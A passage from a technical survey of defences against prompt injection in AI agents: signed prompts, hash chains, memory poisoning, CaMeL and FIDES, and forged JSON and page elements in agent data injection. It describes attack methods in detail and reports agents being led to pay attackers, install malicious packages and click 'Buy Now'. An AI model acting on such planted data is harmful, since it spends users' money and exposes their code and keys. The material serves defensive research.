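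Peh tested the signature check itself with a single forgery. The planted text closed the real fence and opened a false one with a trusted rating and an invented signature, and the gateway rejected the prompt. Simpler measures would also have stopped this forgery. Replacing the angle brackets in the review with harmless codes, as XML rules require, would have kept the false tags as ordinary text, but Peh's prototype omits that step. A random separator would have made the boundary just as hard to fake.

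The gateway's strictness causes two problems. A stranger who types a false fence into a GitHub comment can make the gateway reject the whole prompt, so the developer's agent never reads the thread. If the stranger misspells the tag slightly, the gateway lets it through as ordinary text, but the model may still treat it as a fence.

Signatures are more useful when time passes between signing and reading. Peh suggests that an application can fence a document when it arrives, store it and retrieve it later. Someone who breaks into the database could then neither change the document nor raise its rating from untrusted to trusted without the private key. If the software adds the fences just before it sends the prompt, the signature protects very little.

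Making and checking the fences takes little time: 0.224 seconds for 100 requests with two fences each, or 2.24 milliseconds per request. This excludes any extra time the model needs to process the tags and rules. Claude took about 267 seconds for 100 requests with fences and 241 without. Gemini was no slower with fences, so part of Claude's difference may be chance.

The hash in an A2AS tag covers a prompt's origin, content and metadata. Neelou and colleagues have software validate the hash before the model processes the prompt. The hash in their example has only eight characters. Like any hash without a secret key, it would not stop an attacker who can replace both the prompt and the tag.

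*Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes a method called Encrypted Prompt, in which the user's device appends an encrypted list of current permissions to the request. The model reads the request and proposes an action, and software checks the action against the permissions before carrying it out. An injection can still change what the model proposes, but it can't add a permission.

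### Authenticated prompts

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, also check actions rather than text, and they extend the check to long chains of steps. In their example, a user asks an agent to analyse quarterly sales data, and the agent turns this into narrower prompts, such as a search for revenue in one report. A hostile document can cause the agent to generate a prompt that the user would never have wanted. Each prompt in their system is therefore a signed object:

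*P* = (*text*, *id*, *parent*, *policy*, *σ*)

*σ* = Sign(*K*, H(*text* ‖ *id* ‖ *parent* ‖ *policy* ‖ *metadata*))

*K* is the agent's private key, and ‖ means joining fields end to end. Each derived prompt also contains its lineage, which is the text and signature of its parent and of the root (the user's original request). Storing only the parent and the root keeps each prompt small, however long the chain becomes.

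Taken literally, the formula would let one signature cover two different prompts. A prompt with the text "pay 10" and the id "07" gives the same joined string, "pay 1007", as one with the text "pay 100" and the id "7". An implementation therefore has to mark where each field ends. *MemLineage* (2026), a design for signed memory entries, does this by fixing one standard encoding for each record, and rejects badly formed records before checking their signatures.

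The policy field lists what a prompt may do. For a new prompt, the software combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation. It keeps only the permissions that all three grant, and every prohibition that any of them contains. In the bug-fix example, this might give:

| Policy | Allowed | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | Read issues, edit code, run tests | Password files |
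| The command-line tool | Edit code, run tests, install packages | None |
| The company | Read issues, edit code, run tests, install packages | Payroll data |
| The derived prompt | Edit code, run tests | Password files, payroll data |

Rajagopalan and Rao prove that permissions can only shrink along such a chain, because an intersection never contains anything that is missing from one of the sets that form it. Before a tool runs, a separate program checks the caller's signature and the combined policy and refuses the call if either check fails, so persuasive text can't change the outcome.

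Suppose a stranger leaves a comment telling the agent to read a password file. The agent may well accept the instruction, write a new prompt and sign it with its own key. The signature is valid because it shows which agent made the prompt, not whether the developer wanted it. The inherited prohibition blocks the call. But if the stranger asks the agent to weaken a security check in the code, the policy allows the edit because the developer's task requires editing code. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

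They also describe policy writing as the biggest limitation, and one of their examples shows why. The policy denies every file whose name contains "credential", and they report that it blocks "cred.txt", but ordinary wildcard matching would not block that file.

Weng and colleagues restrict the model even further. In their system, a staff member approves a list of steps in advance. Each step contains the hash of the next one, so a single signature at the start fixes the content and order of the whole list. The software releases one step at a time and allows a tool call only if its arguments meet that step's constraints. A hijacked model can still propose other calls, but the software won't carry them out. In tests that included AgentDojo, this brought the attack success rate close to zero, with what Weng and colleagues call acceptable utility.

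The method suits fixed office procedures, and Weng and colleagues exclude agents that choose tools and arguments freely as they work. The developer with the bug couldn't sign the right command in advance, because she won't know what it is until her agent has read the thread.

### The hash chain

Rajagopalan and Rao propose authenticated context to protect the agent's history. They use "context" to mean the conversation, intermediate results and other state that the application stores. Each context belongs to one identified user or agent, and nobody else can update it. It also has a sequence number that rises by one with each update. A request signed when the number was 7 is refused if an attacker resends it after the number has reached 8.

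The software also computes a new fingerprint after every step:

*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(*H*ₙ ‖ *σ* ‖ *result*)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, *H*ₙ is the fingerprint before the step, *σ* is the agent's signature on the tool call, and *result* is what the tool returned. Suppose the developer's agent first reads the GitHub issue and then runs the project's tests. The starting value *H*₀ is the hash of the initial state. The two updates are

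*H*₁ = SHA-256(*H*₀ ‖ *σ*₁ ‖ *thread*)

*H*₂ = SHA-256(*H*₁ ‖ *σ*₂ ‖ *test output*)

and the software keeps *H*₂ as the latest value.

That night, someone with access to the stored history inserts a sentence into the thread saying that the developer has approved all further commands. The next morning, the software recomputes the chain before it resends the history to the model. The altered thread gives a different value, *H*₁′, which goes into the second computation and changes the final value to *H*₂′. Because *H*₂′ doesn't match the saved *H*₂, the software rejects the history.

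Now suppose that a stranger had already posted the same sentence as a comment when the agent read the issue. The agent signs the call, GitHub returns the thread with the comment in it, and the software hashes exactly what arrived. Every later check succeeds:

| What happened | First value | Second value | Comparison with the saved value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interfered | *H*₁ | *H*₂ | Matches |
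| Someone changed the stored thread afterwards | *H*₁′ | *H*₂′ | Fails |
| The thread was hostile when the tool fetched it | *H*₁ | *H*₂ | Matches |

In the last case, the chain preserves an accurate record of the attack, which can help an investigator later but won't stop the agent from acting on the comment.

The chain detects changes only if the attacker can't also replace the saved value. As with a single hash, someone who can rewrite the whole record can alter the thread and recalculate every value after it. In the MACAW implementation, each tool also signs its result, so the attacker would need the tool's key too. A simpler precaution is to keep the latest value and its sequence number on another machine. This also reveals deletion of the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

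A record can also be false when it is written. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) includes a test in which a log entry records a successful operation that never took place. The software detects the false entry by comparing the log with the actual changes. A hash chain would still have verified with the entry included if an authorized program had written it.

### The claim of 100% detection

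Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks with no false alarms and added 1.8% to the running time. They list six categories of attack, which they call exhaustive: injection, disguised commands, gradual changes of purpose, poisoned context, chains of harmless-looking tool calls, and replay. They give a representative attack for each category but don't state how many attacks they ran, which models they used or how many harmless tasks the system let through. They deferred the full evaluation details to appendices, to be added if the paper was accepted.

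Rajagopalan, the lead author, works for MACAW Security, and the system extends that company's platform. This connection makes the missing details more important, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

The list of categories also leaves out agent data injection. A stranger's comment that passes for the maintainer's could lead the agent to make an edit the policy permits, and neither the signatures nor the hash chain would reveal it. The defence against gradual changes of purpose depends partly on a language model, which scores how far a step has moved from the user's original request. Rajagopalan and Rao call this layer advisory in one table, but in another they list the guarantee for the same category as cryptographic.

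### Tampering with stored memory

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They began with an ordinary injection, a reply on X asking the agent to send the writer money. The agent did so, first on a test network and then with real Ether. Putting outside text in data tags and telling the agent not to obey it stopped this attack, except when the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel.

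This happened because ElizaOS keeps the agent's memory of conversations from all users and platforms in one database and adds earlier exchanges to the context. A record of a genuine transfer made the new request look normal.

Patlan and colleagues then added false memories in two ways. In the direct attack, they wrote an instruction into the database to send all future transfers to the attacker's address. When a user later asked for a transfer on a test network, the agent sent the tokens there. In the indirect attack, a user on Discord sent a message that imitated the format of saved conversations and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question, but the software saved the whole message. When another user asked for a transfer on X, the agent found the false history and paid the attacker.

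An integrity check, such as a signature on each entry or a hash chain, would give different results for these cases:

| Attack | How the text entered the memory | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| False instruction in the database | The attacker wrote to the database directly | Fails, unless the attacker also has the signing key |
| False history sent through Discord | The agent software saved a real message | Passes |
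| Request that exploits a genuine earlier transfer | The agent software saved a real transaction | Passes |

Patlan and colleagues call for strong integrity checks right after describing the Discord attack, but a check for later changes would have missed both that attack and the one on ChatGPT's memory. A reliable record of who sent each message, together with a rule that one person's messages can't enter another's context, could have stopped the Discord attack. Rajagopalan and Rao's system has such a rule, but applying it to ElizaOS would remove one of the framework's features, memory shared between users. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), which extends this kind of attack to web-browsing agents, also calls for strict memory isolation and integrity guarantees.

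Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of cryptocurrency tasks on top of AgentDojo. They placed the attacker's text either in a tool's output or in a summary of past actions that the software had supposedly retrieved from memory. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest model they tested, attacks through tool output almost never succeeded, but attacks through memory succeeded 55.1% of the time.

The models tested are now old, and the comparison may exaggerate the effect of memory itself. The software put the false memories next to the user's request, where instructions usually appear, and introduced them with a neutral phrase. It wrapped the text placed in tool output in a conspicuous "important message". A fairer comparison would use the same position and wording for both. Still, the result supports signing stored memories, or at least giving them no more authority than the text they came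 from.

Fine-tuning helped too. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on examples with false memories and tested it on 31 simple tasks with 121 attacks. The attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the share of cases in which the model did what the user wanted rose from 44.6% to 85.1%. They didn't report an adaptive attack on the trained model, and other models with this kind of training have done much worse against adaptive attacks.

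When a false memory does get in, the agent may use it to write further entries, each with a valid signature. *MemLineage* therefore records which entries derive from which. It finds these links by using a second language model to score how strongly one entry depends on another. Because the entries may contain an attacker's text, the second model is also open to injection, so its instructions tell it to treat everything it reads as data. The deterministic tests replaced this model with a script that returned preset scores, so they don't show how well a real model would trace the links.

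## Tracking where data came from through to the tool call

Suppose the agent software has verified the maintainer's signature on one comment and marked a stranger's comment as untrusted. The model reads both and writes a command. That command is new text, so neither the signature nor the untrusted mark applies to it, and a program that inspects the tool call can't tell which comment the command came from. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that data loses its markers once it enters a model's context, for example through a summary.

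Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, attaches a label to each value and computes a new label for anything derived from it. In an ordinary program, the computer can follow a value through every operation. But a language model mixes its inputs, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating them again as an open research problem. It is safest to assume that every word of the output may depend on every word of the input. Under that assumption, one stranger's comment makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted, and the agent soon can't do anything important. Most designs therefore keep external data away from the model that chooses the actions.

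### The two-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads external data. The quarantined model reads external data and has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes values between them. The bug fix would go as follows:

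1. The privileged model asks for the GitHub issue. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the maintainer's command in VAR1. The controller sends the thread to the quarantined model and stores its answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks to run VAR2, and the controller substitutes the real command.

A comment that tells the agent to email a password file can't add a step, because the privileged model, which plans the steps, never reads the comment. The privileged model may read an answer only if it is one of a fixed set of categories, so the answer can't contain an instruction.

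Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and it fails if the user pastes malicious text into the request. He learned two years later that a stranger's comment can also make the quarantined model return the wrong command in step 2, which the controller will then run.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a general rule. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this rule with current models, so their six patterns all restrict what the agent can do:

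| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
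| Two models | A quarantined model handles the data | Change the values it returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

For a software engineering agent, they recommend only the two-model pattern.

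### CaMeL on the GitHub example

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, introduces CaMeL, which follows the "code, then execute" pattern and adds labels to deal with the flaw in Willison's design. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Before the agent fetches any data, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.

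For the developer's request, the program might have three lines:

| Line of the program | What the interpreter does | Sources on the label |
|---|---|---|
| thread = read_issue(412) | Fetches the thread | GitHub, anyone with an account |
| fix = ask_quarantined("Find the maintainer's command", thread) | Stores the quarantined model's answer | GitHub, anyone with an account |
| run_command(fix) | Checks the policy before running anything | |

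*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a CaMeL policy as a Python function that receives the tool call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A sensible policy for run_command would accept only commands from the user or the maintainer. Here "fix" fails the check, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the developer to approve it.

The check fails even if no stranger has interfered, because the label records who could have influenced the value. If the tool instead labelled each comment with its author, the program could select the maintainer's comments by their role field and send only those to the quarantined model. The command would then pass the check, because its source would be the maintainer. This works only if the tool returns comments as separate records, since a model that had to split up raw text could mistake a forged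 comment for the maintainer's.

CaMeL checks each call when the program reaches it, which can waste a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must analyse an alert and then disconnect a computer, under a policy that requires approval for disconnecting. If the program has no approval step, CaMeL detects the violation only after the whole analysis has run. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a finite set of states and checks every path before the program runs. When a path breaks a policy, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and repairs the program. CaMeLoT can reject a safe program because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times.

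### Influence through branches

An attacker can influence a program without supplying any of the values it uses. Suppose the privileged model writes a program that sets "version" to 5, changes it to 4 if the thread recommends version 4, and then installs that version. Both numbers come from the privileged model, so if labels are passed on only through copying and calculation, both would be labeled trusted, even though the thread determines which version the agent installs.

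CaMeL's strict mode also tracks this kind of influence. A value set inside a branch gets the condition's label as well as its own. If the thread recommends version 4, the thread becomes one of the sources of "version", and a policy can block the installation. *PolicySniff* (2026) notes that strict mode also addresses leaks through errors, where planted text makes a program fail and the failure changes what an outsider can observe.

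The tracking has gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) cites an analysis by Garby and colleagues, who found that the interpreter can miss the influence of a branch the program doesn't take. For example, if the thread doesn't recommend version 4, the program skips the assignment, and "version" can keep its trusted label even though its value depended on the thread. They also found that CaMeL can leak information when it retries failed programs, because the pattern of policy failures depends on the data.

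A branch steering attack uses planted data to choose among a program's permitted branches. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes two properties that a defence needs. Control-flow integrity means the agent takes only actions in the authorised plan. Data-flow integrity means untrusted data can't choose the branch or set the critical details of an action. A fixed program provides only control-flow integrity.

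*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an attack in which an advertisement on a web page contains a fake cookie notice. The agent's plan already includes closing cookie notices, so it clicks the fake one and goes to the attacker's site. According to the paper, policies like CaMeL's don't transfer to agents that operate a screen. This is presumably because the coordinates of a click reveal little about its effect.

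### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that lets the agent choose its steps as it goes. Each label has an integrity part, which is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which can be a list of permitted readers. If the model derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* is the join of theirs:

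ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

The result is untrusted if either input is, and only people on both lists of readers may read it. Suppose the developer's agent summarises a private log file together with an email from a customer:

(T, {developer, Ana, Ben}) ⊔ (U, {developer, Ben, customer}) = (U, {developer, Ben})

FIDES has two basic policies. The first allows a consequential call, such as running a command, only if both the decision to make the call and its arguments have trusted integrity. The second allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data. The agent therefore can't run a command taken from the summary, and it can send the summary to Ben but not to Ana or the customer.

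FIDES also keeps a label for the context of the planner, the model that chooses the next step. When a tool result would make that label more restrictive, FIDES puts the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or inspect it. Inspecting an untrusted variable makes the whole context untrusted. The planner can still search and read, but can't take consequential actions.

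The quarantined model can also give a restricted answer, such as yes or no when asked whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it, although the attacker can still make the answer wrong.

FIDES's guarantee covers only direct flows of data. An outsider may still learn something by observing which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would rule out most tool calls with visible effects once the agent had read anything secret.

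### Security and utility on AgentDojo

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with no successful injections within its threat model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. The threat model leaves out attacks that only change text, such as a planted passage that makes a summary misleading.

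Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful injections, after they had reviewed AgentDojo's results by hand, and the percentage of tasks completed without an attack:

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
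| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The paper's main result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both enforce policies. Averaged over the four workplaces, enforcing policies cut the basic agent's utility from about 84% to 42%, while FIDES reached 50%. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES's lead rose to 16 percentage points.

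AgentDojo's own checker counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues reported zero after excluding cases where the software had blocked the action, where only text changed, or where the policy allowed the action, as with some Slack messages. They also labelled as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks target. A company setting up such a system has to work out for itself which fields an attacker can reach.

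Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these comparisons are unfair to FIDES. In practice, an agent without labels asks a person to approve every consequential action, whereas FIDES needs approval only when a call fails its policy. Their successor, Prudentia, tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid unnecessary violations. They counted the approvals each agent needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed with o3-mini:

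| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% compared with 73.2%). Kolluri and colleagues assume a person would catch every malicious call they were asked to approve.

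On WASP, whose browser tasks use copies of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia stopped every attack without requiring any approvals. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. But the user tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never needed to read what strangers had written. The bug fix is harder because the agent has to read the thread to get the command.

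### The adaptive evaluation of June 2026

Defences that act outside the model had mostly been tested against fixed lists of attacks, as model-based defences had been before Nasr and colleagues tested them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on Progent, a defence that acts outside the model. They did not test CaMeL or FIDES.

Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules, but it doesn't track where the arguments came from. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can loosen them after reading tool results. The adaptive attack targets that model with planted text that presents the malicious action as a necessary step that someone has already authorised, so that the model will add it to the rules.

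Narisetty and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces, paired them with all the attacker goals there, and ran everything three times. The average attack success rates were:

| Workplace | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
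| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. Its gentler wording, meant for the rule-writing model, may also have made the agent less likely to follow the planted instructions, so the low success rate could be due to a weak attack. The Workspace results don't help the comparison because the small model did not follow the planted instructions there even without a defence.

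Under the standard attack, Progent also lowered average utility from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

This is weak evidence that such defences resist a determined attacker. The attack was a single handwritten template, whereas Nasr and colleagues kept optimising theirs. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own tools of this type, and they describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They say the next thing to test is an attack that uses only permitted actions, and branch steering is one way to build it.

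### What these systems cost

Someone has to write the policies. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's task changes with every request, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, so the right permissions change too.

A single mistake can be enough for an attacker. The same paper describes an attack on Claude Code, which required approval for many commands that could send data out but not for "ping", a tool that tests network connections. Instructions planted in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address delivered the keys to the attacker's server.

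Policies are also hard to reuse. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of a comparison on another benchmark because transferring its interpreter and policies would have required replacing the core of the defence.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) addresses where policies should come from by building a profile of an agent's purpose from the company's rules, the agent's assigned role and its configuration. A detector that used this profile separated good from bad AgentDojo runs with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.909 for an existing detector. The detector still makes mistakes, so it can't give the guarantee that a fixed policy does.

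These defences also restrict tasks whose steps depend on the content of the data. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks this way, along with 10% of travel tasks and over 40% of banking and Slack tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of them, as intended. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences.

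The usual answer is to ask the user to approve each call, but people who get too many requests start approving them without looking. Willison expects users to click "OK" as fast as they can. Prudentia reduces the number of requests by letting the user endorse data instead. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement covers the whole text, so if the developer endorsed the GitHub thread to use the maintainer's fix, the stranger's comment would become trusted too.

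### From a verified signature to a label

All these systems depend on someone labeling data correctly when it enters, and Narisetty and colleagues found this step poorly specified in every system they surveyed. A signature check could supply some of the labels. Costa and colleagues suggest something similar for email, where mail servers can authenticate the sender's address.

FIDES's model allows an integrity label to be a list of possible writers instead of T or U. When two texts are combined, the new label includes everyone on either list. Suppose the agent software verifies the maintainer's signature on a comment and labels it {maintainer}, while unsigned comments get the label {anyone}. If the quarantined model reads only the signed comment, the command it extracts has the label {maintainer}, even though the signature doesn't cover the model's new text. If it reads the whole thread, the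 label becomes {maintainer, anyone}. A policy that lets run_command accept text only from the developer or the maintainer would allow the command in the first case and block it in the second.

The policy also has to respect the limits on each key's use. If the software turned every valid signature into a plain T, the maintainer's comment would have as much authority as the developer's request, and so would a comment signed with a stolen key.

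According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. If a GitHub tool's developer forgot to add labels, a stranger's comment would pass the same checks as the maintainer's signed one.

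## False data that passes as trusted data

A label such as {maintainer} protects an agent only if ordinary software attaches and checks it. Most agents instead give the whole tool result to the model, which must infer who wrote each part. An attacker can exploit this with agent data injection, which Choi and colleagues described in July 2026.

### Trusted and untrusted fields in one tool result

A single tool result usually mixes trusted data, which the tool or the agent software generates, with untrusted data, which outsiders write. When an agent calls an email tool named get_emails, for example, the context gains these parts:

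| Part | Who determines it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The tool name, get_emails | The agent software | Trusted |
| All field names, such as "sender" and "body" | The email tool | Trusted |
| The values of "email_id" and "sender" | The email service | Trusted |
| The values of "subject" and "body" | Whoever wrote the email | Untrusted |

"Trusted" describes where a value comes from, not whether it is correct.

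What keeps these parts separate is punctuation, at three levels. Some marks separate a tool call from its result and from the next call, others separate one record from the next, and others separate the fields inside a record. An attacker can imitate any of them. With *I* for the instructions, *T* and *U* for trusted and untrusted data, and *A* for the attacker's text, a successful attack looks like this:

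Agent data injection: LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*))

Agent data injection leaves the agent's instructions unchanged, whereas instruction injection adds the attacker's text to them. A model that never mistakes data for an instruction can therefore still be vulnerable to agent data injection, and a monitor that compares the agent's task with the user's request will not detect it.

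Zhang and colleagues use the similar name "data injection" for made-up work experience hidden in a CV. The claim is false, but the model correctly reads it as part of the CV, so the attack is not agent data injection.

### Why a near miss works

Tools often return their results in JSON, a format that puts each text value between double quotation marks. If the text contains a quotation mark, the tool escapes it by putting a backslash in front. A parser reads the result one character at a time and keeps track of whether it is inside a value. Inside a value, it treats an escaped quotation mark as part of the text and ends the value only when it reaches an unescaped one.

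A language model has no such rule. It has learned from examples that quotation marks, colons and braces in a certain arrangement usually begin a new record, and the arrangement is still recognisable when each quotation mark has a backslash in front. Suppose that a user called eve456 comments on the GitHub issue, and that the body of her comment imitates the end of one record and the start of another, by a maintainer called alice:

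| Reader | Comments found | Author of the command |
|---|---|---|
| A JSON parser | One, by eve456 | eve456 |
| A model that falls for the attack | Two, by eve456 and alice | alice, a maintainer |

Choi and colleagues call the technique probabilistic delimiter injection. They tried it on GPT-5.2 with several substitutes for the real punctuation:

| Punctuation in the forged JSON record | Attack success rate |
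|---|---|
| Curly quotation marks | 43.3% |
| Single quotation marks | 42.6% |
| Escaped double quotation marks | 41.8% |
| Dollar signs instead of quotation marks | 38.8% |
| Escaped quotation marks, with parentheses instead of braces | 35.8% |

A parser would accept none of these as the start of a new record, yet the success rate hardly depends on which one the attacker uses. The overall shape matters much more. Across six models, complete forged records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose forged fields that didn't form a valid record. The forgeries may work because programs often store JSON inside other JSON, so the training data contains many escaped quotation marks that do mark real fields, but nobody has tested this explanation.

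Web agents usually give the model a plain summary of the page, with one line for each button or piece of text. Choi and colleagues found that these agents don't escape the punctuation this format uses, so an attacker can include the real delimiters in the page's text. Even a strict program would misread the page if it had only the summary.

*Agent Data Injection*, an analysis by the Vietnamese technology company FPT IS, argues that the flaw isn't in the model, which reads exactly the structure it receives. That fairly describes an unescaped page summary but is wrong for JSON, where the tool returns an unambiguous record and the model misreads it. Escaping would make the page summary unambiguous too, but the JSON results suggest that many models would still misread it.

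### Three attacks on working products

Choi and colleagues first attacked web agents. When a user asks for a summary of the reviews on a shopping page, the agent's page-reading tool strips the page down and numbers each remaining element. The tool keeps a map from these numbers to the real elements, but the model never receives this map. To click an element, the model gives its number, and the software looks it up in the map.

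The attacker posts a review containing a fake entry for a "Read More" button, labeled with the number that the tool will give to the real "Buy Now" button. The attacker can predict this number because the tools number elements in order. When the model tries to click "Read More" to see the rest of the review, the software clicks "Buy Now". The attack doesn't change the page's real buttons or the tool's map from numbers to buttons. Antigravity, a Google coding agent that can also browse, lists screen coordinates next to the numbers, and the researchers could forge those too.

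In the second attack, a forged maintainer's comment recommended installing a malicious package as the fix. The coding agents fetched issues with one of two tools made by GitHub. One of these tools can return comments as JSON or as plain text, in which bold type and line breaks separate the comments. The attack worked on both formats.

In the third attack, the attacker forges a step in the agent's own history. A developer asks her agent to review a pull request and merge it if it looks good. Normally, the agent reads the description with one tool call, then fetches the code with another. The attacker writes a description that imitates the end of the first tool result, followed by a call to fetch the code and a result showing a harmless change. The agent treats the code as already fetched, reviews the harmless change and merges the real one, which in the demonstration added a malicious script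 to a login page.

Claude in Chrome and the three coding agents asked the user for approval, but the messages didn't help much:

| Forged data | Vulnerable products | What the approval message showed |
|---|---|---|
| Element number | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | In Claude in Chrome, that the agent wanted to click, but not on what |
| Comment author | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | In Claude Code, the command, described as the maintainer's suggestion |
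| Tool history | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | In Claude Code, the merge command and the number of the pull request |

The second message is the most troubling because the deceived model wrote the description, so a user who reads it carefully is more likely to approve the command.

Choi and colleagues also forged the sender of an email in ChatGPT and Claude, and forged a message from a channel's administrator in Claude Code when it was connected to Slack. These proofs of concept all show that the attacks can work on real products, but not how often they succeed.

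The attacker has to know the format, and how hard it is to learn depends on which program builds it. GitHub's tools display their format openly, and the researchers recovered the page formats by reading source code or taking apart the browser extensions. The markers around tool calls exist only on the model provider's servers, so the researchers used a jailbreak to get the models to output the format, which isn't guaranteed to work. Choi told The Hacker News (*New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick*, 2026) that the jailbreak had worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini with varying effort, and that a company's small models, which are easier to jailbreak, tend to share a format with its large ones.

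### Vendors' responses and later versions

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser hadn't replied when the paper came out. Choi told The Hacker News in July 2026 that all three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned." There were no public reports of anyone using the attack outside research. No independent replication seems to have appeared since.

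The problem persists in newer models. Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection* that the click attack on Claude in Chrome still worked with Claude Opus 4.8. According to FPT IS, the July retest also covered Claude Sonnet 5. In that version, the user approved a plan before the agent had read the page, so the plan listed only harmless steps. The model recognised the trick only after placing the order. It then refused to click "OK" on the receipt, which didn't affect the purchase.

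According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the August 2026 release can now act without asking the user each time. Probes scan each tool result for likely attacks, and a classifier blocks actions that don't match the user's original request. In tests, no attacks from professional red-teamers succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5 with both safeguards on, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

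These are good results, but Anthropic describes the attacks as hidden instructions and gives no separate figure for forged page elements. The classifier's response to the click attack probably depends on what information it receives. Clicking "Read More" fits a request to summarise reviews, so a classifier that relied on the model's description of the click would allow it. If the software instead looked up the number and gave the classifier the real button's label, "Buy Now", the click would clearly not fit the request.

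Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes a related attack in which an email contained a fake conversation history meant to convince the model that it had already handled the message safely.

### Tests on six models

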